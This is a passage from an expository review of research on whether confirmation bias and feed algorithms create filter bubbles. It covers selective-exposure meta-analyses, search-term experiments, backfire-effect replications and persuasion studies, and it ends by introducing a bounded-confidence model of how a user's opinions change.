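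None of these reviewers calculated an average. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009), Hart, Albarracín and colleagues averaged the results of 91 studies from 67 reports, which they divided into 300 groups with just under 8,000 people in all. The average preference for agreeing information was 0.36 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 0.39, which is between a small and a medium effect by the usual convention.

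### What the average means

The figure is easier to picture as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hart and colleagues used this conversion, where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the effect in standard deviations:

ln(odds ratio) = 1.81 × d

An effect size of d = 0.36 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, so someone choosing between an agreeing and an opposing article will pick the agreeing one about 66% of the time.

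The two-to-one ratio doesn't hold for every kind of choice. If people decide about each article separately and open half of the opposing ones, an odds ratio of 1.9 means they open about 66% of the agreeing ones, or 1.3 agreeing articles for each opposing one. On a feed, where people open few of the posts they pass, the ratio is closer to two. Someone who opens 5% of opposing posts would open about 9% of agreeing ones.

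What people end up reading also depends on what is on offer. If each agreeing article is 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as each opposing one, then:

odds of an agreeing pick = (agreeing articles / opposing articles) × 1.9

If Ruth's friends and local paper supply four articles for rent control to every one against it, 80% of the articles she reads would agree with her even if she had no preference. With the average preference that Hart and colleagues measured, she would choose 66% agreeing articles from a balanced list and about 88% from this supply. De facto exposure can therefore easily outweigh the preference. The preference alone would leave her reading fairly mixed unless something else, such as a feed algorithm, made the supply one-sided.

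An average also hides differences between people. A figure of 66% could mean that everyone slightly favours their own side, or that a third of people always choose their own side and the rest choose at random. A platform that learned from the first population would slant everyone's feed slightly, while one that learned from the second would put a third of users in very tight filter bubbles and leave the other feeds balanced.

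### When the preference grows, shrinks or reverses

Among the 300 groups, one scored −1.50, a strong preference for opposing information, and another scored 3.32, a strong preference for agreeing information. By a standard formula, about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between groups rather than chance. Hart and colleagues therefore compared groups by the circumstances in which people chose.

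| Circumstance | Preference for agreeing information (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Which side's information was more useful for a task | Agreeing 0.54, equal 0.38, opposing −0.39 |
| Connection to the person's lasting values | Strong 0.51, weak 0.24 |
| Closed-mindedness on a personality test | High 0.69, low 0.11 |
| Commitment to the view | High 0.43, moderate 0.24, low 0.15 |
| Confidence in the view | High 0.23, moderate 0.37, low 0.45 |
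| Quality of the agreeing information | High 0.41, moderate 0.37, low 0.00 |
| Quality of the opposing information | High 0.40, moderate 0.37, low 0.01 |
| Information received just before choosing | Challenging 0.27, none or balanced 0.38, supporting 0.16 |
| Personal consequences of the issue | High 0.39, low 0.35 |
| Chance to change one's mind later | Yes 0.37, no 0.36 |

The figures for commitment come only from studies that varied it. The others include every group that Hart and colleagues could classify.

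Usefulness had the most striking effect. In some experiments, participants expected to debate the issue, so they needed to know what their opponents would argue. When opposing information was more useful, people chose about two opposing items for each agreeing one, the reverse of the usual ratio. Only 11 of the 300 groups were tested under this condition, but the finding makes sense, since barristers also prepare by reading the other side's case. People scrolling through a feed rarely have a debate to prepare for, and in groups with no such task the preference for agreeing information was 0.39.

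People were more selective when they had publicly defended a view or put effort into it, and less selective when they felt sure they were right. The most selective reader may therefore be someone who has invested a lot in a belief and worries that it's wrong. The preference was stronger for politics (0.46) and for religion and values (0.48) than for business decisions such as whether to extend a manager's contract (0.20). At 0.46, a person choosing between two political articles would pick the one they agreed with about 70% of the time.

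Experimenters nearly always raised or lowered the quality of the articles on both sides together, so the results for quality could mean that people avoided the strongest challenges to their views, as dissonance theory predicts, or only that they were drawn to good articles that agreed with them.

These comparisons are mostly between different studies, which could differ in other ways. Hart and colleagues checked them against experiments that varied the circumstance directly and found similar patterns for most. But some rows are based on very few groups (six each for high and low closed-mindedness). The main circumstances together explained only about 20% of the variation, so nobody can yet predict precisely how choosy a given group of readers will be.

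### Missing studies and artificial choices

If journals reject experiments that find no effect, the average of published results will be too high. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each group's result against its size. Rejected studies would leave a gap where small groups with weak results should be, but they found none. Dissertations and theses reported a larger preference than journal articles (1.00 against 0.35), the reverse of the usual pattern. Hart and colleagues suggest that the long controversy made editors willing to print null results.

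This is only partly reassuring. Seven groups came from the dissertations, and eight groups from other unpublished documents averaged 0.28. A typical group had about 27 people, and half the groups came from work published by 1981, long before psychologists began registering their study plans in advance. The older experiments on dissonance had similar weaknesses.

The task is also unlike ordinary reading. The most common list had two agreeing and two opposing items, and participants could not choose to read about another subject. Most participants were university students, who showed a weaker preference for agreeing articles than the few groups of other people (0.35 against 0.66). In three-quarters of the groups, participants did not give their views anonymously, and their preference was weaker than that of anonymous participants (0.32 against 0.45), perhaps because some wanted to look open-minded.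 Preferences were stronger when lists were longer. All of this suggests that the experiments could understate the preference people show when alone with a phone. But they could also overstate it, because a typical list makes each article's position clear, while many posts on a feed have no obvious side.

### Choosing news online

Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, tested whether a news organisation's name alone attracts or repels readers. They showed Americans news headlines randomly attributed to Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. Republicans and conservatives preferred stories labelled Fox and avoided CNN and NPR, while Democrats and liberals avoided Fox and divided their attention between CNN and NPR. The pattern also appeared for stories about crime and travel. Travel stories contain few political arguments to avoid, so at least some of these readers were choosing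 a source they liked or trusted, regardless of the story's content.

To study what people do after opening an article, which headline choices don't show, Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Jingbo Meng (2009), in *Looking the Other Way*, built an online magazine with articles on both sides of several political issues and secretly logged how 156 students used it. The students spent 36% more time on articles they agreed with. Feeds use viewing time to choose what to show, so this difference matters. But the students still spent about 44 minutes on opposing articles for every hour they spent on articles they agreed with.

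Readers on social media also respond to cues other than political labels. Messing and Westwood, in *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media*, added recommendations from other users to news stories from partisan sources. Strong recommendations made people more likely to choose a story, and when recommendations were present, people chose their own side's sources no more often than chance would predict. If Ruth sees that thousands of people have recommended the economist's post, she may read it despite its author. But her friends' recommendations could have the opposite effect if most of her friends share her politics.

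People also choose entertainment over political content. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson described experiments in which viewers could switch from partisan talk shows to non-political programmes. Many did, and partisan shows had less influence on the audience as a whole than when everyone had to watch. Researchers cannot observe this effect when they offer participants only political articles. Suppose that out of 100 picks, a person chooses 70 items on cookery and comedy, 20 on politics they agree with and 10 on politics they oppose. They still prefer agreeable politics two to one, but a feed based on their picks would probably recommend mostly entertainment.

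### Seeking agreement and avoiding challenge

When someone picks one article from a pair, researchers can't tell whether the agreeing article attracted them or the opposing one put them off. The difference matters if a feed ranks posts by clicks. Suppose a user opens 10% of neutral posts. If she seeks agreement, she might open 15% of agreeing posts and 9% of opposing ones. If she avoids challenge, she might open 10% of agreeing posts and 6% of opposing ones. The ratio of agreeing to opposing is the same in both cases. But in the first, she opens opposing posts almost as often as neutral ones, so the feed would keep showing some of them. In the second, the feed would rank them below nearly everything else.

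In *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett (2009) separated seeking agreement from avoiding disagreement by recording which stories 727 readers of two partisan news sites chose, and how much agreement and disagreement they expected from each. Expected agreement made readers modestly more likely to open a story, while expected disagreement made them only marginally less likely to. Once they had opened a story that challenged them, they showed no sign of abandoning it early. As regular readers of partisan sites, they might be expected to avoid the other side more than most people do.

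A survey also supports this. Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2013) reported in *Americans don't live in partisan news echo chambers* that people who used news sources that shared their views were more likely to use opposing sources too. The likely reason is that some people follow politics closely and others hardly at all. For the same reason, Hart and colleagues excluded studies that offered only one side. A Nixon supporter who missed the news about Watergate may have been avoiding it, or may just not have read newspapers.

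### Searching with one's beliefs

The results people see on a search engine depend partly on what they type. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how much beliefs affect what people type and what they learn from the results. In the first study, 768 participants rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the effects of caffeine, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then rated whether each term leaned towards one answer.

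Most search terms didn't lean either way. The share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. People's beliefs weakly predicted which way their terms leaned, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 people searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had chosen themselves. Only 8% of them said they had picked their words to confirm what they believed, and leaving those people out barely changed the result. This fits the positive test strategy, the habit of testing a guess by looking where it predicts a positive result, better than it fits a wish to be agreed with.

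Leung and Urminsky then assigned search terms at random. Some people typed "Nuclear energy is good" into Google and others typed "Nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The differences on other topics ranged from 0.29 for crime rates to 1.08 for caffeine. To check that the search results, rather than the terms, had changed people's opinions, the researchers showed another group identical results under three different search terms. Opinions did not differ between the terms.

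In real searches the effect must be much smaller, because few people type such loaded phrases. For nuclear energy, 17% of terms leaned one way. Even if every one of those matched the searcher's belief, and balanced terms moved nobody, searching would push supporters and opponents apart by only about 0.17 × 1.39, or 0.24 standard deviations. A more natural experiment also found a smaller effect. People typed their own query about a food they had chosen, and the search engine secretly replaced it with a search for either the food's benefits or its risks. The difference in opinion was about 0.35 standard deviations. (The paper prints 1.97, which appears to be the standard deviation itself.)

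Scientific American reports that broadening search results reduced the effect of narrow searches, while pointing out the bias in people's search terms did little. Participants rated the broader results as just as useful and relevant as standard ones, which suggests that they were not determined to hear only agreement.

Searching does not always reinforce a belief. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment on misinformation about Koreans in Japan, in which the researchers told some participants to search for support for what they already thought. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the instructions, most of all among believers who had been told to look for confirmation, perhaps because there was little good support to find. But it also made people's feelings towards Koreans colder. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*,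 an experiment on health information, a negative prior belief led people with low health literacy to view fewer pages that contradicted it, and people with high health literacy to view more.

### Larger samples and freer choices

In *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation*, Rahmani Azad, Spampatti and colleagues (2025) asked 2,226 people in the United States, China and Germany to choose between two unmarked boxes 15 times. One box always produced a real social media post calling for climate action, and the other a post that cast doubt on climate science or policy. People had to discover which was which, but in a separate test with 500 Britons, labelling the boxes made no difference to their choices.

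People showed a slight preference for agreement. Each standard deviation of belief in climate change multiplied the odds of choosing the pro-climate box by 1.14. People one standard deviation more convinced than average chose it about 56% of the time, and people one standard deviation less convinced chose it about 50% of the time. The preference was far weaker than two to one, perhaps partly because many of the less convinced still accepted that the climate was changing, so neither box clearly matched their views. Rahmani Azad and colleagues also excluded anyone who never tried one of the two boxes, which removed some people whose choices were very one-sided, but including them gave similar results.

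The preference grew as the rounds went on, even excluding the first five, when people were still learning what the boxes contained. A task with a single choice could not show this growth. People may have come to trust the agreeable box more, or they may have tired of arguing with the posts in the other one. People's concern about the climate diverged in line with the boxes they chose only in the United States. Since people chose their own boxes, this doesn't show that the posts caused the divergence.

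Format, as well as opinion, may affect what people choose to read. Wimmer and colleagues offered people three texts favourable to migrants: a short story, a journalist's account of one refugee and a fact sheet. They tested whether people who disliked the message would prefer it in a particular form. Because all three texts took the same side, the experiments could not measure a preference for one side over the other. Among 548 people, those with warmer attitudes to refugees were more likely to choose a story over the fact sheet, with odds about 1.5 times higher for each standard deviation of warmth. A second experiment with 1,023 people found practically no effect, with odds ratios of 1.02 and 1.03.

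Wimmer and colleagues pooled the two experiments, got an odds ratio of 1.19, and concluded that people who disagree with a message prefer it as plain facts. The second experiment should count for more than it does in this conclusion. It was nearly twice as large as the first and easily big enough to detect the original effect, so the true effect is probably very small. A third experiment, with 220 people, showed why format could matter to a feed. Those who picked the journalist's account mainly expected an emotional experience, and those who picked the fact sheet mainly expected thorough information. Ruth may finish the tenant's story and skip the economist's argument because she wants a story rather than an argument.

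Researchers can also learn what people want by letting them adjust the algorithm. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a news recommender and tested it on 102 American voters in late 2021. The recommender started from each person's answers to a political questionnaire and learned from their votes for or against 30 articles. Half the users could also see what it had inferred about them and move sliders to get more left-wing or right-wing articles on each of 11 topics.

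On a scale of extremeness from 0 to 2, recommendations became 0.20 points milder for people with sliders and 0.08 points milder for people without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with sliders, those who started with the most extreme third of recommendations made them 0.40 points milder, while those who started with the mildest third made them 0.15 points more extreme. Each of these groups had only about 17 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits an earlier finding by Sean Munson and Paul Resnick (2010) that some readers are averse to challenge and others seek variety.

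Variety fell by about the same amount in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 (all articles from one part of the political spectrum) to 1 (an even spread across it). Users with sliders often chose milder news, but they did not end up with a wider range. Most people without sliders believed they had seen diverse articles, but far fewer thought so after Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of what they had been sent. This gives some support to Pariser's complaint that people cannot see their own bubble, at least in a system that was told their politics at the start.

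### Replying to people one disagrees with

These experiments all test what people choose to read or watch. *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias* (Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere, 2023) examines what they choose to answer. In three experiments, 320 German students read invented forum comments for and against alternative medicine, which people argue about fiercely in the comment sections of German newspapers.

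In the first experiment, 96 students read 24 comments, chose which ones to answer, and wrote their replies. Students were more likely to answer comments that were further from their own attitudes, and each extra standard deviation of distance raised the odds of a reply by 35%. Two coders rated all 553 replies to check that students weren't writing to say they had been persuaded. Replies to opposing comments mostly argued against them.

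The second experiment is the most informative because it varied only the question. Buder and colleagues randomly assigned 118 students to rate, from 1 to 4, either how much they wanted to read more about each comment or how much they wanted to reply to it. For each standard deviation that a comment was further from the student's own view, willingness to read more fell by 0.27 points and willingness to reply rose by 0.20. Students were especially keen to reply to opposing comments that they thought were poor.

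In the third experiment, Buder and colleagues varied how many comments in the discussion agreed with the student. Students were most eager to reply to opposing comments when nine of the twelve comments agreed with them. When most comments disagreed with them, they were no less willing to reply in general, but they no longer favoured opposing comments. Students in the mostly agreeing discussion also became slightly more extreme in their views than those in a balanced one, by 0.26 points on a nine-point scale, though this difference was only just statistically significant. It might have come from reading nine comments they agreed with or from wanting to rebut the other three.

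The average effect on replies was small, at 0.16 standard deviations, and all the participants were German students reading about one topic. The first two experiments date from 2014 and 2015. In the third, Buder and colleagues excluded 57 participants because of a badly designed check on whether students had noticed the balance of comments, although the results were similar with those students included. In the second and third experiments, students only said whether they would like to reply, which is easier than writing a real reply that takes time and may start a quarrel.

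Even so, the reversal is a problem for the simple version of link 1, because a feed algorithm learns from both clicks and replies. Suppose Ruth opens 10% of agreeing posts and replies to 1% of them. If her clicks follow the average found by Hart and colleagues and her replies follow the average found by Buder and colleagues, she will open about 5.5% of opposing posts and reply to about 1.3%. An algorithm that counts only clicks will favour the agreeing posts. It will favour the opposing posts only if it also counts replies and gives each one more weight than about 14 clicks. For someone who opens posts at the same rate as Ruth but replies five times as often, the threshold is about three clicks.

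## Experiments on how people react to what they read

Ruth's feed can polarise her only if reading it changes her opinions or her feelings about the other side (link 4), whether it fills up with posts she agrees with or posts she wants to argue with. Researchers test this by choosing what people read and asking for their opinions afterwards, usually in the same sitting. These experiments don't test links 1 to 3, and they can't show what months of reading would do.

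People might interpret whatever they read as support for their own side. If so, even a balanced feed will drive them apart, and the filter bubble is hardly the cause. If they instead move towards whatever they read, one-sided feeds will drive the two sides apart, while a balanced feed will leave them about as far apart as before.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence that people twist what they read to fit their beliefs. They picked 48 of 151 Stanford undergraduates, 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw a card with the result and rated how much their opinions had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read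 about the study's methods and what critics said of them, judged the study's quality, and rated the change in their opinions again.

In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students rated the quality of two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty is a deterrent and one suggesting that it isn't. Supporters of the death penalty gave the first study 1.5 and the second −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups showed biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's views. Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that the mixed evidence had polarised the students, based on the changes the students reported in their support for the death penalty.

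| What the students had read | Supporters' reported change | Opponents' reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the pro-deterrence study | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result of the anti-deterrence study | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Pro-deterrence study with details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Anti-deterrence study with details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies in full | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both groups reported that their views moved towards a study's result when they had seen only the result, but after reading the details and the criticism, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it had just read.

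These figures are the students' own accounts of how they had changed. A supporter who has just criticised a hostile study may say that it left them more in favour of the death penalty, when they mean only that the study was bad. In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found plenty of biased assimilation, and again found polarisation in the changes people reported on the death penalty. But researchers can also ask for people's opinions before and after the reading and work out the difference. According to the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, nobody who repeated the experiment this way has found that the groups polarised. Some individuals may still do so. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people do go from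 a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently. They distinguished this from starting out neutral and settling on a moderate view.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) measured participants' opinions before and after they read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control. This makes the findings harder to dismiss than those of studies without such measurements. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger and accepted them uncritically, but thought up objections to the others. Their attitudes then became more extreme, especially if they knew a lot about politics or already held strong views.

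Neither Taber and Lodge nor Lord, Ross and Lepper before them had a randomly chosen control group that didn't read the arguments. People who answer questions about gun control twice in an hour may become firmer just because they have been thinking about it. On the other hand, some people picked for their extreme answers will have answered more extremely than usual that day, and they will look more moderate the next time whatever they read.

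### Evidence assigned at random

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) provided the missing comparison by running three experiments in which they randomly assigned the evidence each person saw.

The first experiment took place in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw invented graphs in which states with strict gun laws had fewer gun deaths, some saw graphs in which those states had more, and the rest saw no graph. In the second, 1,169 people recruited online watched two videos about raising the federal minimum wage, either both in favour, both against, or one of each. A placebo group watched dull videos about the details of state wage laws. The third reused the death-penalty materials from 1979 with 686 people who held clear views. Each person read two reports, each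 of which could support deterrence, count against it or be inconclusive.

The table shows how much people's opinions differed as a result. The comparison group saw no graphs in the first row and one item from each side in the other two. The death-penalty figures include small corrections from a later *Errata* note.

| | Opponents, agreeing information | Opponents, challenging information | Supporters, agreeing information | Supporters, challenging information |
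|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | −3 | +2 | +1 | −7 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars an hour) | −0.70 | +0.60 | +1.40 | −1.70 |
| Support for the death penalty (1–7) | −0.08 | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.65 |

The signs in the two "challenging" columns would be reversed if people reacted against evidence they disliked. Guess and Coppock made 24 such estimates, including some for other questions, and 23 were in the direction of the information. Only 11 were statistically significant on their own, but chance would hardly ever produce such a lopsided count.

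The third experiment also explains the result from 1979, because participants who reported moving far apart had hardly moved. In this experiment, 118 people read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had. When Guess and Coppock asked them how their opinions had changed, supporters reported moving 2.58 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.06 points away from it, which were bigger shifts than the students had reported. Yet on the ordinary seven-point question, supporters who read the mixed reports were only 0.19 points more favourable than supporters who read two inconclusive ones. Opponents were 0.06 points more favourable, when polarisation would have made them less so. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

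An average could still hide a minority who reacted against the evidence. If so, opinions should vary more among people who saw evidence than among people who didn't. Guess and Coppock mostly found no such difference. The exception was one pair of opposing minimum-wage videos, after which the standard deviation of support for a rise was 2.09, compared with 1.64 in the placebo group. Some viewers may have reacted against a video, but opinions would also vary more if one video persuaded some people and the other persuaded others.

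### The backfire effect

The backfire effect is an extreme case of resistance, in which correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, made the idea famous. According to *Nudges in a post-truth world*, participants in the experiment read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added an official report's finding that Iraq had none. Conservatives who read this correction were more convinced that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who didn't.

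That experiment dates from 2005. When Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives too, according to *Processing political misinformation*, which also reports two newer experiments without any backfire. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested for the effect on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where the effect ought to appear, but no correction produced it.

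Everyone moved towards the facts, but partisanship still affected how far they moved. In an interview with Poynter (2016), Wood and Porter said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. A person can accept a correction without changing their attitude. Someone who learns that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, for example, may still support the war for another reason.

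### Moving in parallel

Coppock argues that these results are typical. In a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), he proposes that nearly everyone who receives persuasive information changes their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, so two groups that disagree will remain about as far apart as before. In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Republicans liked the idea more than Democrats did, but the article raised support in both parties by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. Most effects are smaller, at around 0.1 standard deviations, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

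Link 4 depends on parallel movement, even though it may seem to be evidence against the filter bubble theory. Suppose Ruth and her brother-in-law, the landlord, are 2 points apart on rent control, and any good article moves either of them by 0.1 points. If both read the tenant's story and the economist's argument, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays at 2 points. If Ruth reads only the tenant's story and he reads only the economist's argument, the gap grows to 2.2. If the backfire effect were common, the economist's article would push Ruth further towards rent control, and a filter bubble would protect her from polarisation.

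In experiments by Guess and Coppock, agreeable videos had a sizeable effect on the minimum wage that supporters wanted, but agreeable evidence barely affected opinions on guns or the death penalty, perhaps because those opinions had little room to become stronger. About 93% of people who initially favoured stricter gun laws still favoured them when they saw no graphs, and supporters of the death penalty averaged nearly 6 out of 7. Challenging evidence had a much bigger effect on both groups. A one-sided feed may therefore affect people with strong views mainly by keeping away arguments that would have moderated those views.

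Opinion polls are also partly consistent with parallel movement. Coppock notes that support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 American demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, including Republicans and white evangelicals. On abortion, however, Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers around 1980 and have since moved far apart. They may have been hearing different arguments, or people may have changed parties to suit their views on abortion, which would widen the gap between the parties even if nobody changed their mind.

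These findings concern opinions about policies, and feelings about people may behave differently. Coppock imagines a progressive who listens to her uncle defend a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. She comes away slightly more willing to spend money on border security but furious with her uncle. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows how an argument could narrow a disagreement over policy while increasing affective polarisation.

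### Harsh judgement without bias

Biased assimilation has appeared in nearly every experiment that tested for it, including those in which nobody polarised. But even an unbiased reader has reason to distrust a source that contradicts their beliefs, and can still be persuaded by it.

Take again the reader who is 80% sure of a claim and meets an unfamiliar source, which is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Averaged over the two possibilities, the source would contradict a true claim 30% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, so after a contradiction the reader's belief in the claim is:

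0.8 × 0.30 / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

A reader who is 80% sure of a claim trusts a source less after it disputes the claim, but still becomes less sure, falling to 63%. A second reader, who starts at 20%, trusts the source more and falls to about 10%. If another source of the same kind then supports the claim, the two readers return to 80% and 20%. They are then exactly as far apart as when they began, even though each, like the Stanford students, preferred the source that agreed with them.

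This doesn't prove that people reason so well, because, as Coppock points out, the rules of probability permit almost any reaction from someone with strange enough assumptions. He imagines climate sceptics who think climate change has a 1% chance of being real. They also think scientists would report warming 99% of the time if it were real and 98% of the time if it were not. If these sceptics follow the rules, a new report of warming raises their belief only from 1% to 1.01%.

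Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarisation can occur without bias. The same fact can mean different things to people with different background knowledge. For example, news that landlords are selling their flats may strike one reader as a chance for tenants to buy and another as a loss of homes to rent, depending on what each knows about local house prices. So if people rate unwelcome evidence as weaker, or disagree more after reading it, a researcher can't tell from this alone whether they are protecting their beliefs or using what they already believe to interpret the evidence.

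Moral conviction also seems to affect how people judge evidence. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a survey experiment with American adults, found that biased assimilation was greatest for attitudes held with strong moral conviction. But people with strong moral convictions are often also very sure of their facts, and that certainty would have the same effect on an unbiased reader.

### Judging whether news is true

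Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, looked at how political agreement affects judgements of real headlines. They combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true stories and of false ones, mostly taken from fact-checking websites. People were generally good at telling them apart, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news.

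Pfänder and Altay distinguish between discernment, which is the ability to tell true news from false, and a general tendency to doubt. Suppose people accept 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones when the news suits their politics, and 60% and 20% when it doesn't. The gap is 40 percentage points in both cases, so their discernment is the same, but they reject twice as many true headlines and accept half as many false ones when the news is unwelcome.

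In the 31 samples that allowed the comparison, people were more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations. Whether the news agreed with their politics made no significant difference to how well they told true news from false (0.08, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.17). There was no clear evidence that people were gullible about news that suited their politics, so political bias in these experiments consisted mostly of doubting news from the other side.

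This scepticism could make a mixed feed less balanced than it looks. If Ruth gives less weight to stories that favour landlords, a feed with equal numbers of stories on each side will still tend to push her towards the tenants' side. The meta-analysis can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because participants rated headlines and did not report whether their opinions had changed. They had also been asked to think about accuracy, which people scrolling through a feed often don't do. The results also depended on the choice of headlines. In three papers that used headlines collected automatically from news sites, rather than falsehoods already picked out by fact-checkers, people were worse at telling true from false and were more credulous than sceptical.

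### Letting people choose first

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what people read. A feed mostly shows people the kind of thing they have chosen before, and people who choose it may react differently from people who would rather avoid it. To test this, researchers can ask people what they would like to read or watch and then assign them something at random, whatever they answered. Arceneaux and Johnson, who let viewers switch from partisan talk shows to entertainment, have also used this design. Justin de Benedictis-Kessner, Matthew Baum and colleagues added a group who got what they chose, because people don't always choose what they say they prefer. In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), they reported that partisan media could polarise both regular viewers and people who would normally avoid it, and that media from the opposing side could reduce the gap between audiences.

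Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, used the simpler version of the design in China. In June 2021, 1,163 internet users picked one of three headlines, which were about the United States condemning China's response to COVID-19, foreign students getting vaccinated in Guangzhou, and monster films. About a third chose the American criticism. Of these, 62% were above average in nationalism, compared with 74% of the others, which fits a preference for agreeable news. Gruffydd-Jones then randomly assigned everyone to read either the criticism or the article about films.

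The criticism had almost no effect on people who had chosen to read it, but those who had not chosen it became more favourable to their government. Their satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8, and they were about 5 points more inclined to call China democratic. An experimenter who ignored people's choices would have found a modest backlash in the whole sample and missed that people who seek out such criticism don't react that way.

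This looks like a limited exception to the rule that people move towards what they read. The Americans were attacking the government's handling of COVID-19, but opinions of that handling hardly changed. The people who had avoided the criticism even became more willing to support an inquiry into the early response, though their approval of their own side in general rose. Like the Thanksgiving guest, they seem to have reacted to the critic more than to the argument. The text was also an insult from a rival power and contained very little evidence, unlike the graphs and reports that Guess and Coppock used.

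The result suggests that feeds could strengthen people's loyalties by showing them hostile material they usually avoid, even if calmer opposing arguments would moderate those loyalties. It provides no evidence that agreeable material strengthens loyalties, because no participants read any.

### Talking with people who agree

Sunstein's case for link 4 rested on groups whose members talk to each other, and discussion may affect people in ways that reading can't. Sara Hobolt, Katharina Lawall and James Tilley tested the effects of discussion in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (2024). They randomly assigned British party supporters to discuss a political issue either with people from their own side or in a mixed group. Those in the like-minded groups ended up more polarised than those in the mixed groups, both in their views on policy and in their feelings about the other side.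 The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from like-minded discussion increasing polarisation and how much from mixed discussion reducing it.

Nobody in that experiment read the text without also joining a group discussion, so it does not show whether like-minded people have more influence than like-minded text. The like-minded groups may have polarised for Sunstein's two reasons, one-sided arguments and the wish for approval, or because people in a discussion have to keep stating their own opinions. Two studies by Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, support the idea that people become more extreme partly because they repeat their own opinions. Kuhn and Lao similarly suspected that people in the death-penalty experiments changed their views because they had been made to think about the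 subject, regardless of the evidence.

If repetition matters this much, people who post may polarise more than people who only read. Ruth could then harden her views by repeatedly replying to the economist, even in a feed full of posts she disagrees with.

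## Mathematical models of users and recommendation algorithms

The experiments so far test one link at a time, mostly in a single sitting, so they can't show whether small effects build up as the four links repeat over years. Researchers can explore this with mathematical models. They write a rule for each link: how a simulated user chooses what to click (link 1), how the algorithm learns from those clicks (link 2), what the user then sees (link 3) and how that changes the user's opinion (link 4). A computer then applies the rules thousands of times.

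A mathematical model shows what its rules for users and recommendation algorithms imply, but not whether real people and platforms follow those rules. It can therefore show that the claim that confirmation bias and cognitive dissonance cause filter bubbles is coherent, or that it needs an extra assumption, without showing that the claim is true.

### A user with limited tolerance

Many of these models use a rule called bounded confidence. Let x be a user's opinion, from −1 (firmly against rent control) to 1 (firmly for it), and let s be the position of a post on the same scale. The user accepts the post only if it lies within a distance e of x, and then moves part of the way towards it:

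new x = x + m × (s − x)

Here m is the share of the distance that the user covers. Posts further away than e have no effect. This is a crude form of confirmation bias, in which people ignore distant views rather than resent them or argue with them.

Suppose Ruth starts at x = 0.3, with m = 0.1 and e = 0.5. If every post in her feed is at 0.3, then s − x is zero and she never moves. If the posts she accepts average 0, each one moves her on average a tenth of the way there, and after ten posts she is at 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.10. But if each post is 0.1 further out than her current position, it moves her by 0.01, and after fifty posts she is at 0.8.

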